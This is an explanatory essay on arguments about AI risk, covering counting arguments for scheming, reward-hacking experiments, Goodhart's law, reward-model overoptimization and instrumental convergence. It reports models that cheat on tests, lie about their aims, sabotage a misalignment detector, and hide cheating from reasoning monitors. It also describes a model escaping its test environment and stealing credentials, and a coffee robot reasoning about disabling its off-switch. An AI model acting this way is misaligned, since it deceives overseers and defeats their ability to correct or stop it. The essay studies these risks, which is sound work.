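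Some people try to predict which goal an AI will have by counting the goals that fit its training record. According to *Counting arguments in AI safety*, the general pattern is that if a process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies this to schemers, which are systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. The argument is that a system that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because most such goals give it a reason to score well now and wait. So more of the systems that would earn a high reward are schemers than non-schemers. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more compelling, which doesn't attempt an exact count but holds that there are enough routes to scheming to take the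 possibility seriously.

Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. They cite a network that learned from 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two numbers below 10,000. Each sum could have any of 19,999 answers. Of all the functions that get the 992 training sums right, only one in 19,999 gets a given new sum right, and about one in 10⁴³ gets ten new sums right. Judging by these counts, the network should have failed on new sums, but it succeeded.

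Networks can also learn functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded a network for doing badly on examples outside its training set, and it reached near-perfect accuracy in training but did no better than chance elsewhere. Ordinary training somehow avoids such solutions, even though they were often close to the good ones it finds.

Belrose and Pope object to relying on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities, and dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give any event a 50% chance. Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI contains a goal as a distinct component. They think it learns many habits for particular situations, and that a goal is a convenient summary of those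 habits.

They imagine a hospital system that drafts many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect that, with enough drafts, the system would pick an absurd plan, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, but not a plot to blackmail the hospital's managers. This is a fair point against expecting the system to scheme, but the plan it picked would still fail to treat the patient.

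Defenders of counting arguments reply that they never meant to weigh every goal equally. If the intended goal has weight *w* and there are *N* rivals with weight *v* each, the chance of getting the intended goal is

w/(w + N × v)

If the intended goal has a million rivals, it has a 99.9% chance when each rival is a billionth as likely as it is, but only a 0.1% chance when each is a thousandth as likely. The difference comes entirely from how likely each rival is, so the argument needs an independent reason to think that the rivals' combined probability is large.

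CoinRun gives Belrose and Pope some support. Many strange aims would have fitted the levels with randomly placed coins, yet the agent learned the simple one. However, their strongest evidence concerns failures that tests reveal, such as a network's inability to add. A schemer would pass the tests on purpose, so machine learning's good record is much better evidence that networks can learn arithmetic than that they won't scheme.

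### When learned cheating spreads

Experiments on reward hacking show more directly what models learn from flawed training. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes one that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also did things the researchers had not trained or told it to do. It lied about its aims, and when the researchers asked for help with code for the study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. CyberScoop quotes the researchers' list of such behaviours, which also includes cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues.

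Further training on human ratings made the model behave well in chats but not in programming. Inoculation prompting, in which the researchers changed the training prompt to say that cheating was allowed, worked much better. The model still cheated but showed far less of the wider misconduct, whereas strict warnings against cheating made the misconduct worse. This is probably because a model that cheats despite a warning learns to break rules in general, while one that cheats with permission isn't breaking a rule. Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting when training its Claude models.

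If the result holds generally, premise 2 is false whether "directed" means *told* or *rewarded*. The training had rewarded cheating on tests, but not framing a colleague.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on four openly available models and found that the misconduct spread unevenly. In one test, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom), the model works as a trading assistant. Its firm will expand its role if one more human manager breaks the rules, and the model can invent a violation. The worst-affected model invented one in 71% of trials, but gave misaligned answers to only 4.4% of a standard set of general questions. The largest model's behaviour hardly got worse, and in one version of the experiment it improved.

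The team also tried penalising models for moving too far from their original behaviour. The models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning now often described honest attempts to solve the problem, so anyone monitoring that reasoning would have missed the cheating.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Inoculation prompting kept its misconduct about as low as in models that had never learned to cheat, although Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit in their own study. Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to approve of cheating and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct score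 was between 0.37 and 0.55 in four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not been trained on the documents. The opinions a model expresses can therefore be a poor predictor of how further training will change it.

Even a successful remedy may only hide the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, they mixed insecure computer code with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 25% were when the prompt asked for the answer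 as Python code. Inoculated models had similar triggers, sometimes including prompts with the opposite meaning to the inoculation prompt. The remedies still reduced misconduct overall, and inoculation left less misconduct when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a much larger experiment in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a large Claude model, Hacker-Opus, on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. But Hacker-Opus behaved well when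 there was no grader and no high score to gain from misconduct, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or planning beyond its current task.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts this with earlier experiments in which models trained on insecure code started giving dangerous advice and naming Hitler as their favourite historical figure. Hacker-Opus learned a narrower lesson, that anything is allowed in a graded task. The essay calls this potentially very good news, because it would leave the model's ordinary conduct intact. Less reassuringly, the researchers could get Hacker-Opus to do things it normally refused by saying that it would be graded and making a grader visible. People had set the target, as with the fake online identities, but nobody had chosen the attacks on other companies as a way to reach it.

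Flawed training environments also occur by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze and reviewed its environments in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. In February, it had discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic thinks flaws it missed may have contributed to incidents that summer in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, though it doesn't consider them the only cause.

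The newest models cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a 25-scenario benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, and several other companies' models had rates above 10%. Even the lowest rate can lead to frequent cheating, because agents meet many opportunities to cheat in ordinary work. An agent that meets 100 a day and cheats on 0.8% of them will cheat at least once on about 55% of days.

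## Outcomes that nobody aimed at: side effects and imperfect measures

According to Premise 1 of the hopeful argument, unlikely outcomes stay unlikely if no person or machine aims at them. The premise doesn't cover cheating on a test, because an agent that cheats is aiming at a score. Side effects are changes that a system causes without aiming at them, so they are the obvious place to look for exceptions.

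### What the objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the best-known reason for doubt. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he warns that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, they may hate the result, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

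Suppose a program divides 100 units of water a day between a farm and the river it comes from. Its objective is to maximise the harvest, which equals the square root of the farm's share. With 50 units the harvest is 7.1, with 90 it is 9.5, and with all 100 it is 10. The last ten units add only about 5% to the harvest, but the program still gives them to the farm because its objective doesn't include the river. A random split would have a 1% chance of leaving the river less than one unit. The program is certain to leave it dry, as a side effect of maximising the harvest.

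So premise 1 is false as stated. A defender can repair it by counting effort aimed at the harvest as effort aimed at whatever the largest harvest requires. But then people must never direct an AI toward catastrophe or toward anything that would also cause a catastrophe if maximised, and the second condition is much harder to check. In the earlier formula for the probability of catastrophe, side effects raise P(C given not A), the chance of a catastrophe that no AI aims at. If they raise it from 1% to 10% and P(A) stays at 1%, the total rises from just under 2% to about 11%.

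Russell wrote "often", which leaves open how often. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* finds the warning plausible when maximising something takes it to values that would not occur naturally, but points out that an objective may require only ordinary values. A program that has to produce a harvest of 7 needs 49 units of water and has no reason to use more. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that a system will go to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. If too much water might rot the crops, uncertainty would make the program hold back, but only as far as the crops were at risk, so any benefit to the river would be accidental.

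### A theorem about missing attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalises this worry as a theorem. The paper describes the world as a list of attributes, such as clean air or free time, and assumes that people prefer more of each. Increasing any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum level. People give a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy toward its maximum.

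Their first result is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

The second result is that optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push people's welfare below any chosen level, provided that two conditions hold. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for any chosen level of welfare, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than that level. This second condition holds, roughly, when each further unit of an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it uses.

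Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources toward the proxy, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, revenue and engagement end at 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

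A critic can reject several of the theorem's assumptions. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the lowest possible level of a neglected good may not be low enough to do much damage. In one of his examples, people value happiness *x* and beauty *y* equally, neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That total is worse than starting with 3 units of each, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. Neth also objects that the theorem's condition excludes any scale of value with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail on those scales too.

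Neth's replacement condition is easier to judge. It requires that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every possible world where that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's. If both hold, fully optimising the proxy must leave people worse off than they started. Beauty meets the condition in the first case, where both features start at 3, but not in the second. Breathable air surely meets it in the real world.

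The assumption that every attribute competes with every other for resources is also questionable. A company that measures only output still has a reason to keep its workers healthy, because sick workers produce less. Its measure omits health, but health is protected as long as it helps output. Finally, the theorem applies to a fixed proxy that is optimised as far as possible, and it does not show how long the decline takes.

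Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the objective completely ignores some attributes. They note that a robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there harmlessly, whereas a superintelligent robot maximising a randomly chosen reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. So even if the default distribution is as harmless as premise 1 assumes, that wouldn't protect people from a very competent agent pursuing an objective nobody thought dangerous.

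The proof assumes an agent that maximises its proxy reward, and training with a reward doesn't guarantee such an agent. No one knows how far the conclusion extends, either. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) formulates the most extreme version, that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. The paper takes no position on whether this is true, but works out what a mathematical model would need to contain to help settle the question.

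### Four ways a measure can fail

Even a proxy with no obvious omissions can stop tracking what it was meant to measure when a system optimises for it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

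Regressional failure happens because selecting for high scores also selects for good luck. Suppose exam marks are the sum of ability and luck, which are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally. A candidate who scores 20 points above average is then probably about 10 points above average in ability. This happens with every inexact measure, but the effect is mild. The top scorer is still the candidate most likely to have the highest ability, though that ability is probably lower than the mark suggests.

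Extremal failure happens when selection moves into a region where the relationship it relied on no longer holds. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmosphere's boundary layer. An engineer who learned the relationship from short towers would mispredict wind speeds several kilometres up.

In causal failure, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. If a developer picks a windy valley and fills it with windmills, the windmills slow the wind. Similarly, two school tests may both reflect what pupils know, but if a teacher drills general exam technique, scores on both tests rise and become a worse measure of knowledge.

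Adversarial failure happens only when somebody else has a different goal. According to a well-known story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Only adversarial failure involves someone working against the measure, and even the cobra breeders wanted money rather than more snakes. Extremal and causal failures can make things worse than before without anyone wanting a bad outcome, so they count against premise 1. When the errors are as well behaved as in the exam, regressional failure only makes the outcome less good than the measure predicted.

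### How a learned judge breaks down

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models, and later work still uses its experiment as a reference point. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then optimise a language model against its scores. Collecting enough human judgements to study this process would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth instead. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimised answers against a proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold model scored them.

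The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence from the original model, they found that these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation improves the score at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after looking at results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

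The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, and the gain is 1. By the best-of-n formula, reaching 4 nats takes about 147 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 would gain only 0.66, and if the curve held that far, choosing the best of 24 million would be no better than taking one answer at random. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36, and the gain falls back to zero at about 55 nats.

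One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top-ranked answer out of 10 was a sponge. Out of 100, it was a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, and here the gold model was wrong too, since it scored the pothole slightly above the sponge. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any remaining gap between the gold model and people.

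Gao and colleagues attribute the loss in the α term to regressional failure and most of the β term to extremal failure. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they were less prone to over-optimisation. The larger language model did not over-optimise more, which is mildly encouraging, but they tested only two sizes. They also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

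In more recent experiments, the true score also fell while the proxy rose. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy was a score on a list of marking criteria. On unfamiliar medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training, then fell to about 28% by step 600 while the proxy climbed to 72%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a steeper fall in a model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on a small test set dropped from 50% to 33%. By the end of the run, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The model's answers were on average 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

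The legal model's accuracy had fallen by a third while its divergence from its starting point was still below 0.01 nats. A small divergence therefore does not guarantee safety, even though developers often penalise divergence to keep a model near behaviour for which the proxy is reliable.

### When the errors have heavy tails

Whether hard selection on a proxy gives good results can depend on how often the proxy is off by an enormous amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the true value plus an error. Huge errors are so rare that they hardly matter if the error is light-tailed, as with a bell curve, but if it is heavy-tailed, as with the size of fortunes or earthquakes, a single error can be far larger than all the others.

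Suppose the true values of a million answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that the best answer is worth about 5. If the errors in the proxy score follow a bell curve of the same width, about half of the top-scoring answer's lead comes from its true value, and selection works well. Now suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/x². The largest of a million such errors will be around 1,000, which is far greater than any difference in true value. The answer with the highest proxy score is then almost certainly the one with the largest error, and on average its true value is no better than that of an answer picked at random. Sampling a billion answers would not help, because the largest error would be even larger.

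Penalising divergence doesn't help here. With the same errors, about one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. If a model gives such an answer once in 10,000 tries, its average proxy score rises by about 100, but it diverges from the original model by less than 0.002 nats because it behaves normally the other 9,999 times. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach any proxy score with arbitrarily small divergence and no gain in true value.

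They also prove that relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and if there is no limit on how good an answer can be. In the two openly available reward models they examined, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for strings of text with extreme scores found only modest scores. But they doubt that real errors are independent of the true value, and future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

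Selecting by an imperfect measure can be worse than not selecting at all if the measure and the goal diverge among the highest-scoring options. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when a measure's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of true value, score and true value can be negatively correlated among those options.

Not every imperfect proxy is dangerous. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks the answers perfectly, so no amount of selection does harm. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a proxy needs to be accurate among the very best answers, not on average. For example, a judge who can't tell a poor essay from a terrible one may still choose prizewinners well.

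### How often current models exploit their measures

Reward hacking is now common enough to measure, though the rates vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives agents tools and opportunities to take shortcuts, found rates from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on Gray Swan's more recent benchmark, where the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models did well.

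Averaging such figures would be a mistake because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, the rate depends on how tempting the tasks are, whether the model can see the scoring code and what counts as an exploit. A comparison within one model family is more informative. R1-Zero is a variant of DeepSeek-V3 tuned with reinforcement learning, and V3 exploited only 0.6% of tasks. This suggests that training pressure can increase exploitation, though the comparison covers only one pair of models. A low rate on one test may not carry over to another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's tendency to use one type of loophole did not predict its tendency to use others.

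Models seem to look for shortcuts more often when problems are hard. *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) tested coding models, not including OpenAI's GPT models, on hard problems they had not seen before, in an environment from which the researchers had removed the answers. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the real fix, and some went on to recover deleted files or search the computer for hidden tests. The paper's explanation is that the models learned the shortcut in training environments that did leak answers, and kept trying it where it no longer worked.

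Cheating can also spoil the measurement of ability. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work, the model did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 tasks.

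Telling a model not to hack usually reduces hacking, but less than one might hope. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives hacking rates on tasks that no model could complete honestly.

| Task | Model | No warning | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
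| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Mythos Preview responded well to the instruction, but Opus 4.6 hacked more often on the computer-use tasks when given it. Instructions may also fail to prevent some kinds of cheating. The software security company Endor Labs confirmed that Claude Fable 5 cheated on 38 of 200 coding tasks, almost always by reproducing published fixes that it had memorised in training.

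Most of these cases are harmless in themselves, and the models were still aiming at a passing score. A simulated business comes closer to a side effect that hurts people. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) describes a test in which Opus 4.6 ran a vending machine company for a year and tried to maximise its profit. It earned far more than earlier models, partly by lying and fixing prices. It promised one customer a refund, then debated whether to pay the $3.50, reasoning that "every dollar counts". Cheating customers was a by-product of pursuing profit, not one of the model's goals.

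### Whether people would notice in time

The natural reply is that people will see the river drying up and change the objective, and the record so far supports this. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known reward hacking has been benign and that designers can usually fix the objective afterwards. The lowest rates on the newest tests suggest that developers can also train away much of this behaviour.

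Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that correcting the robot's proxy at regular intervals can work in their model. Each time, people give the robot a new proxy made of the attributes where extra resources would currently do the most good. Every step is an improvement as long as the robot doesn't waste resources and makes only small changes between updates. They add that the robot must not interfere with the updates.

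Speed makes this hard. In the recommendation system example, suppose revenue and engagement grow by one unit a month while diversity and well-being decline as a result. The total value goes from 16 to 17.6, 18.8, 19.7 and 20, then slips to 19.5. With monthly checks, people can see the fall after a loss of half a unit. If the system works six times as fast, the total at the first check is 16, the same as at the start, and people may conclude that nothing has happened. By the second check, the total is 14.1.

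People also have to be able to see the loss. Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method requires people to measure the attributes they left out because they couldn't measure them. He suggests instead that people keep optimising until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse, and it would probably work for a policy whose harm shows up quickly. It works less well when the harm takes a decade to appear, as with the police force that neglected its programme for ten-year-olds, or when nobody can undo the harm.

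Fresh feedback also helps, with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, adds β × d × ln k to the true score. In the earlier illustration, where the peak gain from one round was 1.36, each doubling of the number of rounds would add 0.94. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in practice, where retraining slows over-optimisation but yields smaller gains each time.

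*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the point where a proxy breaks before reaching it, and concludes that developers need to limit optimisation in principle. The first claim is a little too strong, since Gao and colleagues predicted how the gold score would behave at values of n far beyond their data. They could do this only because they had a gold score to measure. Developers who optimise for what people really want have no such score, and by the time the decline is obvious it may be hard to reverse.

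### Harms that need no aim

Strong optimisation for one objective can cause harms that nobody aimed at if correction comes too late. Resources drain away from whatever the objective omits, pollution builds up, and quality falls wherever nobody measures it. The optimisation must be strong, because a program with little influence over a river can't dry it up, however badly its designers chose its objective. Machines that covered the Earth with factories could cause human extinction in this way without any hostility toward people.

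Other harms require sustained planning, mainly because people respond. They would notice a dry river, complain, and send someone to switch off the pumps. To keep the river dry for years, a system would have to hide the damage or disable the switch, and find a way round each new countermeasure. Hunting down every last person would be harder still, since survivors would scatter and adapt. An imperfect measure won't produce campaigns like these by accident, so a version of premise 1 holds for them. But the harm need not be the final goal of the planning. A program that aims only at a larger harvest could hide the damage and disable the switch to keep the pumps running.

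## Means that serve almost any goal

Disabling the switch on its pumps would be an instrumental goal for the harvest program, meaning a goal that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. A program with the opposite aim, pumping water back to keep the river full, would have a reason to disable the same switch. Both programs would also need electricity and money, and both would do worse at their original objectives if somebody rewrote them.

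Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would share instrumental goals like these. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea, which researchers call the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In his version, some means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual list includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. The thesis applies only to systems that act on final goals, and Drexler thinks developers can avoid building such systems. Where it does apply, premise 2 can fail even for an AI that has exactly the goal people gave it, because the AI will put some of its effort into things nobody mentioned.

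How much effort goes into such means depends on the task. Suppose a robot makes one chair a day and could spend ten days building a machine that doubles its output. If it has 100 days, building the machine first leaves 90 days at two chairs a day, for 180 chairs instead of 100. The robot then spends a tenth of its time on a machine that nobody asked for. If it has only 15 days, building the machine would leave it with 10 chairs instead of 15, so it just makes chairs. Building the machine produces more chairs only when the robot has more than 20 days.

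A sensible carpenter would also build the machine, and nobody would object. But the same reasoning becomes dangerous when the useful materials belong to someone else, or when a person who can switch the robot off is in the way.

### Fetching the coffee

Stuart Russell's best-known example is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He used it in a 2019 online discussion, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. Russell replied that the robot needs no such drive. If a person might switch it off and the robot can prevent this, doing so is part of the best plan for fetching the coffee.

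Suppose there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off on its way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it delivers the coffee 99% of the time. If it disables the switch, it delivers the coffee every time. Counting a delivered coffee as 1, disabling the switch gains 0.01, so a robot that only maximises this score will do it unless it costs more than 0.01. In general, it disables the switch if

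p × V > c

where p is the chance that someone switches it off, V is the value of finishing the task, and c is the cost of disabling the switch.

LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off. That is true of a single coffee, although by then the robot has already disabled the switch. Longer tasks are a bigger problem for this reply. If the robot has to bring one coffee a day for a year, with a 1% chance each day that someone switches it off for good, it will deliver about 96 coffees on average instead of 365, so disabling the switch would gain it about 269 coffees.

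LeCun also thought that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of the objective. The numbers partly support him, since a penalty of 0.02 for touching the switch protects it when the robot has to bring one coffee, and a penalty of 300 protects it in the year-long task. Designers can easily choose a large penalty, but they also have to decide what it covers. If it covers only touching the switch, the robot can gain the same 0.01 without penalty by locking the kitchen door to keep the person out. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such caveats to write into an objective one by one.

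LeCun wanted designers to be able to add new terms to the objective when problems appeared, since he did not expect them to think of everything in advance. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks when that caused trouble. Russell answered that this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Facebook's software also had no way to resist the change. A more capable system might have one, and it would have the same reason to use it as the coffee robot has to disable its switch. If there is a 1% chance that someone will change the robot's job to fetching tea, its chance of delivering coffee is again 99%, and blocking the change is worth 0.01.

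If all this failed, LeCun expected force to work, since even a very intelligent machine would be open to physical attack and people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. Zador added that a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation. If guards stopped 5% of the coffee robot's attempts to disable its switch, trying would lower its chance of delivering the coffee from 99% to 95%, so even these weak guards would deter it. But if people had noticed the robot misbehaving and were 50% likely to switch it off, guards would deter it only if they stopped more than half of its attempts. Guards therefore deter the robot less as people become more likely to switch it off.

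Russell called this line of defence terrifying. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, took him to mean that the guards would carry weapons and could be misaligned themselves. LeCun compared them to a police force with authority only over machines.

LeCun's most interesting remark may have been that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. In the coffee example, the drive to disable the switch is worth only a hundredth of a coffee, so almost any built-in objection would outweigh it. But even a weak drive decides what the robot does if nothing opposes it. Russell is right about a robot that values only coffee, which LeCun rightly says nobody should build. They disagree about whether designers can build in objections that cover enough cases. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not, given what the remaining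 0.1% could mean.

*Fetch The Coffee!*, a reaction to the debate, offers LeCun a better defence. A robot built only to carry cups can't do much harm, so a dangerous one would have to be a general assistant that can follow requests it was never trained on. To fetch coffee, it has to work out whose coffee to fetch, how much, whether a photograph of coffee will do, and whether it may freeze the coffee to avoid spills. It would be odd if such a robot got these unstated details right but thought that killing someone on the way was fine. General intelligence may therefore bring some safeguards that nobody has to add separately.

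A commenter replied that the assistant's real goal would be something like satisfying requests, and that fetching coffee well would reveal little about how it might pursue that goal. For example, it might breed creatures that constantly make easy requests. The defence also assumes that an AI which understands what people would object to will act on that understanding, but designers would have to arrange this separately.

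### Why most goals favour staying on

Russell's calculation starts with one known goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what an agent would do across all the goals it could have. Turner, the first author, also argued, under the name TurnTrout, that reward need not become a system's target.

The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the world has a finite number of states and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each action leads to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and each state carries a reward. The agent is assumed to act optimally, so it gets as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

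The proof works by swapping rewards between states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a version of Pac-Man simplified to three endings. A ghost kills Pac-Man, or he survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. If his goal gives death a value of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, he will run into the ghost. Swapping the values of death and the cherry produces a goal that sends him to the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple produces one that sends him to the apple. Each goal that favours death can be paired this way with two that favour survival, and no goal is used twice. Of the six ways to assign the three values, two therefore favour death and four favour survival. With 1,000 ways to survive, death would be best in one of every 1,001 assignments.

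The general result compares two actions, where the possible futures after the first include a relabelled copy of all those after the second. Under some further conditions on how the states connect, at least half of the reward assignments that make one action better than the other make the first one better. Turner and colleagues apply a version of this to a patient agent, which cares about its average reward over an unlimited time. If the agent could settle permanently in any of several states, most reward functions make it best to avoid any particular one of them, including shutdown.

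They define power as how well an agent could do on average over many possible goals. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average, an agent that can choose between two gets 2/3, and an agent that can choose among n gets

n/(n + 1)

With nine states to choose from, the average is 0.9. Seeking power in this sense means keeping options open, which can be harmless or even helpful. Turner and colleagues note that an agent crossing a room would usually avoid breaking a vase, because it can't undo the damage.

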